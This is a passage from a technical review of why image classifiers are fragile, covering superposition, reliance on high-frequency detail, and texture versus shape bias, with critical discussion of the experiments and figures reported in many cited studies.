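The correlation also fell as the layer widened in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 0.80 to 0.33. The network's accuracy without an attack stayed between 94.5 and 97.2 per cent, so the trend does not depend on the narrow layer making the network much less accurate.

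However, widening the layer cut the overlap by four fifths but raised the transformers' accuracy under attack by only about two percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the weakness isn't just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred, noisy and similarly damaged images did improve, from 50 to 77 per cent. But the small gain under attack also suggests that overlap between classes in the last layer is not the main reason these classifiers are fragile. Features in earlier layers may overlap too, and this experiment did not measure them. The researchers say that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

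Their account of transfer may also apply less well to very accurate networks. When they started from a transformer already trained on more than 14 million other images, it reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the arrangement of the classes varied from run to run. They suggest that networks arrive at a shared arrangement because the same classes are hard for them to distinguish.

### Whether adversarial training always reduces superposition

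If overlap is what makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a different measure. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, compute each feature's share *p* of the total activity, and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}.$$

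Four equally active features give *F* = 4. If one of them accounts for 97 per cent of the activity and the others for 1 per cent each, *F* is only about 1.2. Dividing *F* by the number of units gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share units. In small networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the value computed directly from the weights.

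Adversarial training raised the number of effective features to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60 per cent on tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the deepest layers disappeared. They suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to give some up.

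This conflicts with Gorton and Lewis's conclusion about ResNet-18. Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, since Gorton and Lewis's networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes and those of Bereska and colleagues only ten. The two groups also measured different things, and neither measured overlap directly. The effective number of features depends on how evenly activity is spread, so it could rise even if the network rearranged its features to interfere less. Bereska and colleagues warn that the autoencoder's settings also affect the count, and that comparisons are more reliable than absolute numbers.

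Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features adversarial training removes. Elimadi used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong and 70 weak, with the strong ones 30 times as large. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the standard network dropped none at two of them. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops non-robust features and has fewer left to store.

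The experiment's design partly explains the result. The strong features dominated the inputs, and the attacks were a tenth as large as the average input, so a typical attack was several times larger than any weak feature could be. The networks had to rebuild the inputs rather than classify them, so the weak features were never cues to a label. Elimadi also chose the four levels from a range in which adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features than standard ones. The experiment shows how the explanation could work. It does not conflict with Bereska's finding that networks with spare capacity can gain features, because a network with five features per dimension has no spare capacity.

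### Evidence from width and depth

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks and reported in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* that, for the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if superposition makes networks fragile, because a narrow layer has fewer dimensions and so should need more superposition to carry the same information.

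That prediction doesn't clearly follow from the superposition account, however. Two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of neurons might have similar amounts of superposition regardless of how the neurons are divided into layers, because a deep network could store some features in one layer and others in the next. But if each layer has to pass on the same information about the image, a thin layer must pack more of it into each neuron, and Huang's results suggest that this need not make a network fragile.

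Huang and colleagues did not measure superposition, and they adversarially trained all their networks, which may already have rearranged or removed overlapping features. They also list earlier studies that disagree about depth and width, including one that found no clear relationship with robustness. *Robust Principles* (2023) adds that Huang and colleagues' fixed ratio of depth to width applied only to networks with three stages on CIFAR-10, and that it was unclear how to extend it to the four-stage networks common for ImageNet. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the superposition account, though it counts against the simple rule that narrower layers are more fragile.

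### How overlap fits with patterns in the data

Superposition is compatible with the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues, which concerns the regularities in images that predict the label, because superposition is about how a network stores those regularities once it has learned them. Stevinson and colleagues present their account as a complement to the earlier one. In their view, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that determine the network's answer. This agrees with Crawford and colleagues' conclusion that non-robust features depend on the network as well as the data.

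The two accounts give different reasons for fragility. In the simple task of Stevinson and colleagues, the correct answer depends on totals and the data contain no fragile cue, yet a network with too few dimensions is easy to fool. Giving it one dimension per class removes the weakness without changing the rule that decides the correct answer. In the earlier example of cats and trucks, cue B is fragile because the classes differ so little in this cue that a small change reverses it, and extra dimensions would not help.

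Both accounts predict that a network of fixed size will lose accuracy when it becomes robust, because it has to give up features either way. They differ on larger networks. If overlap is the main problem, adding neurons should let a network keep its features and still become robust, which fits the finding of Mądry and colleagues that robust training needs larger networks. If the useful features are themselves fragile, even a larger network will have to give them up to become robust.

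Superposition alone does less well at explaining the experiment in which networks learned from perturbed images with wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features. But if a faint wheel pattern pushes a network towards "cat" only because the two features' directions overlap, learning to associate wheels with cats will not help a new network recognise real cats. For the training to work, at least some features in the mixture must occur more often with cats. Elhage and colleagues found that networks with too few neurons to represent every feature separately tend to place features that occur together close to one another, so some of the overlapping features may well meet this condition. The perturbation would then contain some patterns that predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed, and others that affect the answer only because they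 share neurons with those patterns.

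## High-frequency detail in images

Ilyas and colleagues showed that faint patterns in photographs predict the labels, but they did not identify those patterns. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Wang, Wu and colleagues proposed a candidate, the finest detail in the image, which people barely see.

### Splitting an image by frequency

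A row of four pixels with brightness 100, 104, 100, 104 is the sum of a constant level of 102 and an alternation of −2, +2, −2, +2. The level has the lowest possible frequency, and the alternation has the highest that a row of pixels can hold, because it changes direction at every pixel. Removing the alternation leaves a uniform grey, while removing the level leaves values close to zero, which a screen shows as almost black.

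A filter's weights determine which part of the signal it passes on. Averaging neighbouring pixels turns the row into 102, 102, 102, which keeps the average brightness but removes the alternation. Subtracting each pixel from the next gives 4, −4, 4, which keeps only the alternation.

The Fourier transform does the same for a whole image, writing it as a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. For one colour channel *X* with height *H* and width *W*, it is

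$$\mathcal F(X)_{k,l}=\sum_{a,b}\frac{X_{a,b}}{\sqrt{HW}}\;e^{-2\pi i\,(ka/W\,+\,lb/H)},$$

where *a* and *b* are a pixel's column and row, and *k* and *l* are the number of waves across and down the image. Each result is a complex number that gives the strength and position of one wave pattern. Researchers usually arrange these numbers in a grid with the average brightness at the centre and finer patterns further out. A circular filter keeps everything within a radius *r* of the centre and sets the rest to zero:

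$$x_{\text{low}}=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(M_r\circ\mathcal F(x)\big),\qquad x_{\text{high}}=x-x_{\text{low}}.$$

The mask *M*ᵣ is 1 inside the circle and 0 outside it, and ∘ means multiplying the two grids entry by entry. For a 32 by 32 image, a radius of 12 keeps 441 of the 1,024 entries. Jo and Bengio (2017) point out in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* that the power of the waves in natural photographs falls roughly with the square of their frequency, which is why the low part still looks much like the original. The high part contains grain, noise and the sharpness of outlines, because an abrupt edge is made up of waves of every frequency.

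### Why people miss it

The filter is defined in cycles per image, while human sensitivity depends on cycles per degree of visual angle. A CIFAR-10 image has at most 16 cycles along a row, so when shown four degrees wide, it has at most 4 cycles per degree in that direction, within the range of 2 to 6 where people see best. A 224-pixel photograph shown ten degrees wide reaches 11 cycles per degree, where sensitivity is lower but a strong pattern is still visible. In enlarged images like these, the fine detail is hard to see mainly because it is faint. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) had to amplify the contrast of the high-frequency part of ImageNet photographs to show it to readers.

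### Correct labels from nearly blank images

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and split the test images into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12 in the Fourier domain. They show eight images that the network labelled correctly both from the whole image and from the high-frequency part alone. It mislabelled the low-frequency part of each, although that part looks almost identical to the original.

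These striking examples are not typical. In a later summary with the same title, Wang (2020) says the effect appears in only about 600 images. Wang also denies that networks prefer fine detail, arguing that nothing in training limits them to the coarse part, so they may learn a mixture of both.

Jo and Bengio tested how much a network depends on this mixture. They filtered CIFAR-10 at a radius of 11, which left the objects recognisable, and trained a 200-layer ResNet on different versions of the images. The figures are the percentage of test images it got wrong:

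| Training images | Ordinary test images | Low-frequency test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2 | 23.4 |
| Low-frequency | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Ordinary, low-frequency and randomly filtered | 5.4 | 7.3 |

Removing the fine detail more than quadrupled the errors of the network trained on ordinary images. A network trained without this detail did almost as well on ordinary images, so the task hardly requires it. Using less than half as many layers made little difference, as a 92-layer network got 25.8 per cent of the low-frequency images wrong.

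Jo and Bengio conclude that networks tend to learn superficial statistics of images instead of abstract concepts. They doubt that the mixed training in the last row fixes this, since it may only adapt the network to these particular filters. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that networks come to depend on fine detail when it is available. Even that may be slightly overstated, because a sharp frequency cut-off leaves faint ripples beside edges that are absent from ordinary training images. Jo and Bengio also judged by eye that the objects were still recognisable and did not measure how well people named them.

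Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on images filtered in the same way, so the test images were not an unfamiliar kind. Networks given only high-frequency detail that is nearly invisible to people exceeded 50 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1 per cent. This is strong evidence that fine detail carries information about the label. Networks also classified more than 30 per cent of images correctly when the images were reduced to blobs of colour. With a milder filter that kept only the lowest 4 per cent of the frequency grid, a ResNet-50 reached 70.8 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent on full images. Much of the information about the label in the fine detail is therefore also present in the coarse part of the image.

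### Coarse patterns first, fine detail later

Throughout training, Wang and colleagues tested a network on low-frequency versions of its training images to see when it learned the low- and high-frequency parts. After one pass through the data, it already classified about 40 per cent of these versions correctly at a radius of 4, which keeps only 49 of the 1,024 grid entries. They infer that the network first learns coarse patterns and then adds fine detail to improve its training accuracy.

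When they shuffled the labels, so that no pattern predicted them, the network needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy. It learned almost nothing that worked at a radius of 4. Learning the coarse part first apparently doesn't help a network memorise arbitrary labels. The researchers conjecture that a network trained on true labels learns the coarse part first because people chose those labels, and people rely on coarse patterns to recognise objects.

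Wang and colleagues also trained networks on either the low-frequency or the high-frequency part of each image and tested them on ordinary images. At a radius of 12, the low-frequency network reached 75.2 per cent accuracy and the high-frequency network 10.0 per cent, the same as guessing, although both had fitted about 98 per cent of their training images. They take this to mean that coarse patterns generalise much better than fine ones. But the high-frequency network had not been trained on images with their coarse part intact, and this strong, unfamiliar input could easily have overwhelmed the fine patterns it had learned. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet experiment avoided this mismatch, and fine detail gave much higher accuracy.

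*Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) reports that networks trained to detect forged images overfit high-frequency detail late in training, and then do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of forgery and under attack.

### Why removing fine detail does not make a network robust

If adversarial examples worked only through fine detail, blurring the image would be a defence. Yin and colleagues tested this by adding wave patterns to images, one frequency at a time. A standard CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. When noise was confined to a small band of the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

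The same trade-off appears with more natural disturbances. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly, averaged over five strengths of each disturbance:

| Images | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96 | 87 |
| Impulse noise (random extreme pixels) | 54 | 69 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 82 |
| Reduced contrast | 82 | 77 |
| Fog | 90 | 73 |

Noise and blur mainly affect fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mainly affect coarse brightness. The robust model loses about twice as much accuracy on fog as on unaltered images, so its lower general accuracy doesn't fully explain the loss on fog. For reduced contrast, the average loss is smaller than on unaltered images, so it is weak evidence by itself.

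Adversarial perturbations made for the standard model spread across all frequencies, so they contained far more fine detail, relative to coarse detail, than photographs do. Those made for the robust model were concentrated at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues conclude that an attacker restricted to low frequencies should still find errors easily. They also do not expect JPEG compression to stop a determined attack, though several researchers had proposed it as a defence because it discards fine detail.

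Frequency doesn't reliably predict which disturbances a network will tolerate. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same frequency content as fog. This training lowered its accuracy in the densest fog from 74 to 46 per cent. Noise and fog can have equally strong waves at every frequency and still differ in how the waves line up to form an image.

Wang and colleagues found that neighbouring weights in the first layer of robust models tend to be similar, which makes the filters act more like the averaging filter above. They then smoothed the filters of a standard ResNet-18 directly. At a budget of about 8/255, its accuracy under a many-step attack rose only from 0.3 to 8.6 per cent, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6 to 63.1 per cent. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3 per cent under the same attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that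 fine detail is one source of the vulnerability, but not the only one. They add that filtering images before they enter the network stops most attacks, but largely by hiding the gradient that attackers follow.

Results from transformers support the same conclusion. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that the way transformers compare image patches weakens high frequencies from layer to layer. Yet the transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified fewer than 14 per cent of images correctly under adversarial attacks with a perturbation budget of only 2/255.

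### A photograph hidden in a map

Fine detail can hold much more information than a hint about a label. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of networks, one that turns aerial photographs into street maps and one that does the reverse. Training on about 1,000 images of each kind rewarded the networks for producing realistic images and for recovering the original photograph from the generated map. But a normal map leaves out most of what the photograph shows, such as roof colours and the positions of trees, so it doesn't contain enough information to recover the photograph exactly.

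The reconstruction was still nearly exact. In one new photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's local contrast, they found a faint, fine pattern in areas that had looked empty.

They added noise to the maps to locate the information. Pixel noise of only about 3 brightness levels out of 256 did almost the maximum damage to the reconstruction, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Noise that varied smoothly over two or more pixels had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in weak, high-frequency detail.

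The researchers also pasted a tree into a photograph at two different places, one at a time, and recorded how the map changed. When they added both changes to the original map, the second network produced a photograph with both trees. The hidden signals were therefore roughly additive, as in Goodfellow's linear account of adversarial examples. By faintly changing almost any map, the researchers could make the second network produce whatever photograph they chose, and an attacker could do the same.

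This experiment shows that convolutional networks can store and recover detailed information in patterns that people miss. It is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, because the two networks developed their code together during training, and no comparable process puts a code for "cat" into a photograph of a cat.

### When fine detail seems to mislead

Fine detail might also mislead a network on an unaltered image. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in object detection, where a network locates and names the objects in a scene. Removing high frequencies lowered the overall score from 35.6 to 27.5 per cent, but the network detected some objects better in 1,684 of the 5,000 images. The researchers saw no clear reason for the improvement.

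In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang and colleagues studied this possibility with the 2,140 ImageNet photographs that only their robust ResNet-50 classified correctly. They call such images "jammed" because they blame misleading fine detail for the standard model's errors. Across other pairs of convolutional networks, the share of jammed images ranged from 3.6 to 5.3 per cent, depending on the design and the robust model's training budget.

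Removing everything outside a radius of 50 from the 224 by 224 frequency grid let the standard model classify 31.8 per cent of the jammed images correctly, the best result among the radii tested. But the filter caused more errors than it corrected. The standard model gained about 680 correct answers on the jammed images but lost roughly 4,900 on the 33,071 images that both models had got right, where its accuracy fell to 85.1 per cent.

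The researchers then tested whether the misleading detail would work in other images by combining the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both models had classified correctly. The standard model gave the jammed image's wrong label to only 0.17 per cent of these hybrids. When they split a jammed image and put it back together, the model gave the wrong label again 99.9 per cent of the time, so splitting and recombining did not cause the low rate. They conclude that the detail misleads only when it is aligned with the coarse structure of its own image. Similarly, Chu and colleagues had found that adding the hidden signal for a tree to a different map did not always produce a tree.

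The transplant rules out a pattern that produces the same wrong label in any image it is moved to, but it doesn't show that jammed images are special. The receiving images were fairly easy ones that both models had recognised, and their coarse part may have outweighed any borrowed detail. Transplanting detail from correctly classified images would test this. If their labels also failed to carry over, the 0.17 per cent figure would reflect how networks combine fine and coarse information in general.

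#### What two ordinary models would show

Two ordinary networks disagree about as often as Zhang's pair did. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) explains that separate training runs can reach a similar error rate while making their errors on different images. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) measured this for an ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, whose accuracies differ by almost as much as those of Zhang's two models. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) compared repeated training runs of one ResNet-50 design. Two runs gave different answers on 15.2 per cent of ImageNet images, and on 5.9 per cent of the images that one of them had classified correctly. Since accuracy was 76 per cent, about 4.5 per cent of all images were classified correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other.

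| Model that is wrong (accuracy) | Model that is right (accuracy) | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 (76.2%) | Robust ResNet-50 (70.4%) | 4.28% |
| Standard ResNet-50 (75.3%) | Standard ResNet-18 (69.8%) | 4.30% |
| Standard ResNet-50 (76%) | Same design, another run (76%) | about 4.5% |

The number of jammed images is therefore not evidence of jamming. Even much weaker networks correctly classify some images that a stronger one gets wrong. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023) compared 466 pairs of ImageNet models. On around 2 per cent of all images, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong, even when the weaker model was up to 20 percentage points less accurate.

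The recovery of 31.8 per cent is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Zhang and colleagues selected images on which the standard model's accuracy was zero, so altering the images could only raise it. Many of the model's answers were probably easy to change, since its average confidence in them was only about 52 per cent. Cropping the edges or painting over a narrow border also restored some correct answers, even though neither specifically removes fine detail.

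Part of the effect may still be real. Robust models depend more on low frequencies, so images that only they classify correctly should often be recognisable from the coarse part alone. To estimate how much of the effect is real, one could replace the robust model with a second standard model and apply the same filter to the images that only the second model classifies correctly. If the filter also restored about 30 per cent of those, misleading fine detail would not be needed to explain the result. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

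Averaging many networks could also help, because it removes much of the accidental disagreement. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, replacing each network with an average of eight cut the share of images from 4.30 to 1.95 per cent. Jammed images that remained after averaging both the standard and the robust models would be more likely to reflect a systematic effect of fine detail.

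## Texture and small patches in place of shape

A network can also rely on features that people see easily but rarely need, such as the wrinkles of an elephant's skin, to recognise an object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) filled the outline of a cat with elephant skin. People still saw a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64 per cent.

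### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as fur or rows of bottles, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly. They then combined the objects with the textures using style transfer. This method adjusts an image until a convolutional network responds to it with a layout similar to its response to the object photograph, and the same filters tend to respond together as for the texture picture. Of the resulting 1,280 images, 1,200 had a shape from one category and a texture from another.

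Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right answer. If *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16, another convolutional network of the time.

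The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, and there can be many of them. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a ResNet-50 that named the shape in 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture in 48.4 per cent. Its shape bias was therefore 19.5 per cent, but it named neither in 40 per cent of the images. Their AlexNet had a shape bias of only 28.2 per cent, so results from different groups are not strictly comparable.

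### Training on restyled images

Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting to make texture useless as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, so the network's design doesn't force it to rely more on texture than on shape. It was also more robust than the standard network to almost every kind of image distortion they tried, except blur.

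Training on restyled images lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 60.2 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image and then briefly on ordinary ones again raised accuracy to 76.7 per cent. It also improved the network's score at locating objects in scenes from 70.7 to 75.1.

Part of the rise in shape bias may come from the test images, in which style transfer applies the texture to both the object and the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled images did. A network could therefore improve its score by ignoring the background, without getting any better at recognising shapes.

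### Adding up votes from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a network that cannot use the overall shape of a large object. It is a ResNet-50 in which single-pixel filters replace many of the 3 by 3 ones, so each internal value depends only on a small patch of the image. The network gives each patch a score for every class, averages the scores over all patches, and picks the class with the highest average. It ignores where the patches are, so five loose wheels would be stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

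Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNets on ordinary and on restyled ImageNet images. The figures are the percentage of images for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses:

| Patch width in pixels | Share of a 224 by 224 image | Ordinary images | Restyled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| 17 | 0.6% | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| 33 | 2.2% | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| No limit (ResNet-50) | 100% | 92.9 | 79.0 |

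Brendel and Bethge's own figures for the two larger patch sizes are slightly higher, at 80.5 and 87.6 per cent. With patches of 17 pixels, a BagNet does about as well as AlexNet. A network can evidently achieve fairly high accuracy on ImageNet without learning how the parts of an object fit together, so such accuracy is poor evidence that it has learned this. But even the best BagNet in the table makes nearly twice as many errors as ResNet-50, so larger structures do help.

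Some of the patches show small shapes rather than texture. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that counted most towards each class, they found beaks for flamingos and the lettering on the cover for book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, they found human fingers against a green background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. The fingers are also a shortcut, like the feeder in the hummingbird photographs.

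BagNets show what is possible on ImageNet, but ordinary networks may work differently. VGG-16 seems to work in a similar way. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into texture-like images that people found hard to recognise, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. They also masked several patches of an image, separately and then together. When the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, the combined effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the separate effects, as would be expected if the network were adding up votes from each patch. In deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts of the image interacted more.

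### Possible causes of the preference

Convolution is an obvious possible cause of the bias towards texture, because each filter covers only a small area. To test whether it prevents networks from learning larger shapes, Hermann and colleagues used images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The researchers also replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content. Its shape bias was 20.2 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for the ordinary version. Each attention layer still covered only a 7 by 7 neighbourhood, so although the bias towards texture does not depend on convolution itself, it could still come from processing small areas.

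Vision transformers can compare distant patches of an image starting in the first layer. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reported that they had a much stronger shape bias than convolutional networks. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) also found a higher shape bias in a transformer, but a ResNet's full pattern of errors was closer to that of people.

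The way training crops and alters photographs had the largest effect on shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. Standard training enlarges a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area. A crop that small may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Using the centre of the photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Another series of experiments kept random crops but added colour distortion, blur and noise, which raised shape bias to 36.1 per cent. Requiring crops to cover at least 64 per cent of the photograph raised it to 48.7 per cent, and applying these alterations more often and training for longer raised it to 62.2 per cent. Over this series, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent, which suggests that texture is useful for this task.

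ImageNet's classification task might reward texture because the dataset contains many dog breeds with similar outlines. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on tasks that did not use the labels. A ResNet-50 that learned to tell how far a photograph had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for one trained on the labels. Contrastive learning gave 37.0 per cent, but a network trained on the labels with the same image alterations reached 40.4 per cent, so the alterations seem to matter more than the objective. This comparison may understate the role of the labels, because the researchers had to train a final classifier on ImageNet's classes for every network.

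A network that prefers texture can still hold information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the internal numbers of networks that had learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape category of a cue-conflict image with 77.9 per cent accuracy and the texture category with 65.6 per cent. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2 per cent for shape and 80.9 per cent for texture. Guessing would give 6.25 per cent. Some of the shape information disappeared in later layers.

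### What adversarial training does to shape bias

If a small perturbation can erase or imitate a texture more easily than an outline, adversarial training should make networks rely more on shape. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared standard networks with robust ones trained on total changes of up to 3. The figures are shape bias in per cent:

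| Network | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4 | 65.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1 | 65.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2 | 70.4 |

Two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images fell in between, at 31.8 and 36.9 per cent.

The robust networks had become worse at using texture, which could by itself have raised the ratio. When Chen and colleagues cut photographs into squares and shuffled them, the standard ResNet-50 classified 58 per cent correctly and the robust one 34 per cent. But the robust network was also better at using shape alone. It classified 22 per cent of silhouettes correctly, against 4 per cent for the standard network, and both networks had correctly classified all the photographs from which the silhouettes were made.

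Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, checked whether lower general accuracy could produce a similar effect. They stopped training one ordinary network early, so that it was about as accurate as some of the robust ones. On restyled photographs from a 200-class dataset, the early-stopped network was right 7 per cent of the time, the same as a fully trained standard network, while the robust networks were right 15 to 21 per cent of the time. Each network's percentage covers only the photographs it had recognised before they were restyled.

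Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) dispute the effect in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Using a new test built from separate images of shapes and textures, they found no significant change in preference among 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s. But they had assumed that adversarial training should not affect the preference, and they counted this result as a sign that their test worked. It therefore can't settle the question, especially since the findings with silhouettes conflict with it.

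### Problems with the test images

Kim and colleagues make a stronger case against the original images. They asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in a sample of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between participants was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. People may sometimes have chosen the shape because they could not tell what the texture was. The ratio also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue, since a network that correctly identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent.

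On Kim and colleagues' own images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a nearly balanced texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But they had chosen ten categories that are easy to recognise by shape and ten others that are easy to recognise by texture, and had made sure that networks could recognise both. This selection makes a balanced result likely, and it also means that no image requires the network to choose between two cues.

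### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise further objections. The textures in the cue-conflict images contain colours and pieces of outline, and the icons that participants clicked were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs in 16 categories, removed as much of one cue as they could, and measured the remaining accuracy. They cut photographs into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names.

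The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs. CLIP is a network that learned to match images with their captions:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
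| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The vision transformer resembles the ResNet-50 trained with modern methods, which counts against the idea that transformers are naturally more sensitive to shape. When tested with the same method, networks for satellite images depended more on texture and those for medical images more on colour, so the preference also varies with the task.

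The comparison between shape and texture is not quite fair, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. We would therefore expect the shuffle to do more damage even to a network that used both cues equally. Comparing people and networks within one column is safer. When texture was reduced, people lost 2 per cent of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20 per cent, so this network depended on texture much more than people did.

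#### Why the two methods can disagree

A network can favor texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still classify images correctly without texture. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points if the animal's skin or fur matches and 2 if its outline matches, and a class that matches neither gets at most 1 point. Shown a cat's outline with elephant skin, the network gives "elephant" 3 points and "cat" 2, so it always chooses the texture and its shape bias is zero. If we smooth away the skin in an ordinary photograph of an elephant, the outline still gives "elephant" 2 points, and every wrong answer gets at most 1. The network loses no accuracy, so the suppression test shows no reliance on texture.

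If some wrong answers could get 2.5 points, the smoothed elephant would be misclassified, but the cue-conflict result would stay the same. How much a network seems to need a cue therefore depends on how similar the possible answers are. Sixteen broad categories such as "bear" and "truck" are hard to confuse. But Burgert and colleagues found the same order of importance among cues on the full ImageNet and on sets of flowers and pets, where the classes are more alike.

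The two groups also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count small contours as local shape. Neither result contradicts the finding from BagNets that many ImageNet images can be classified correctly from small pieces of the image.

### Current models compared with people

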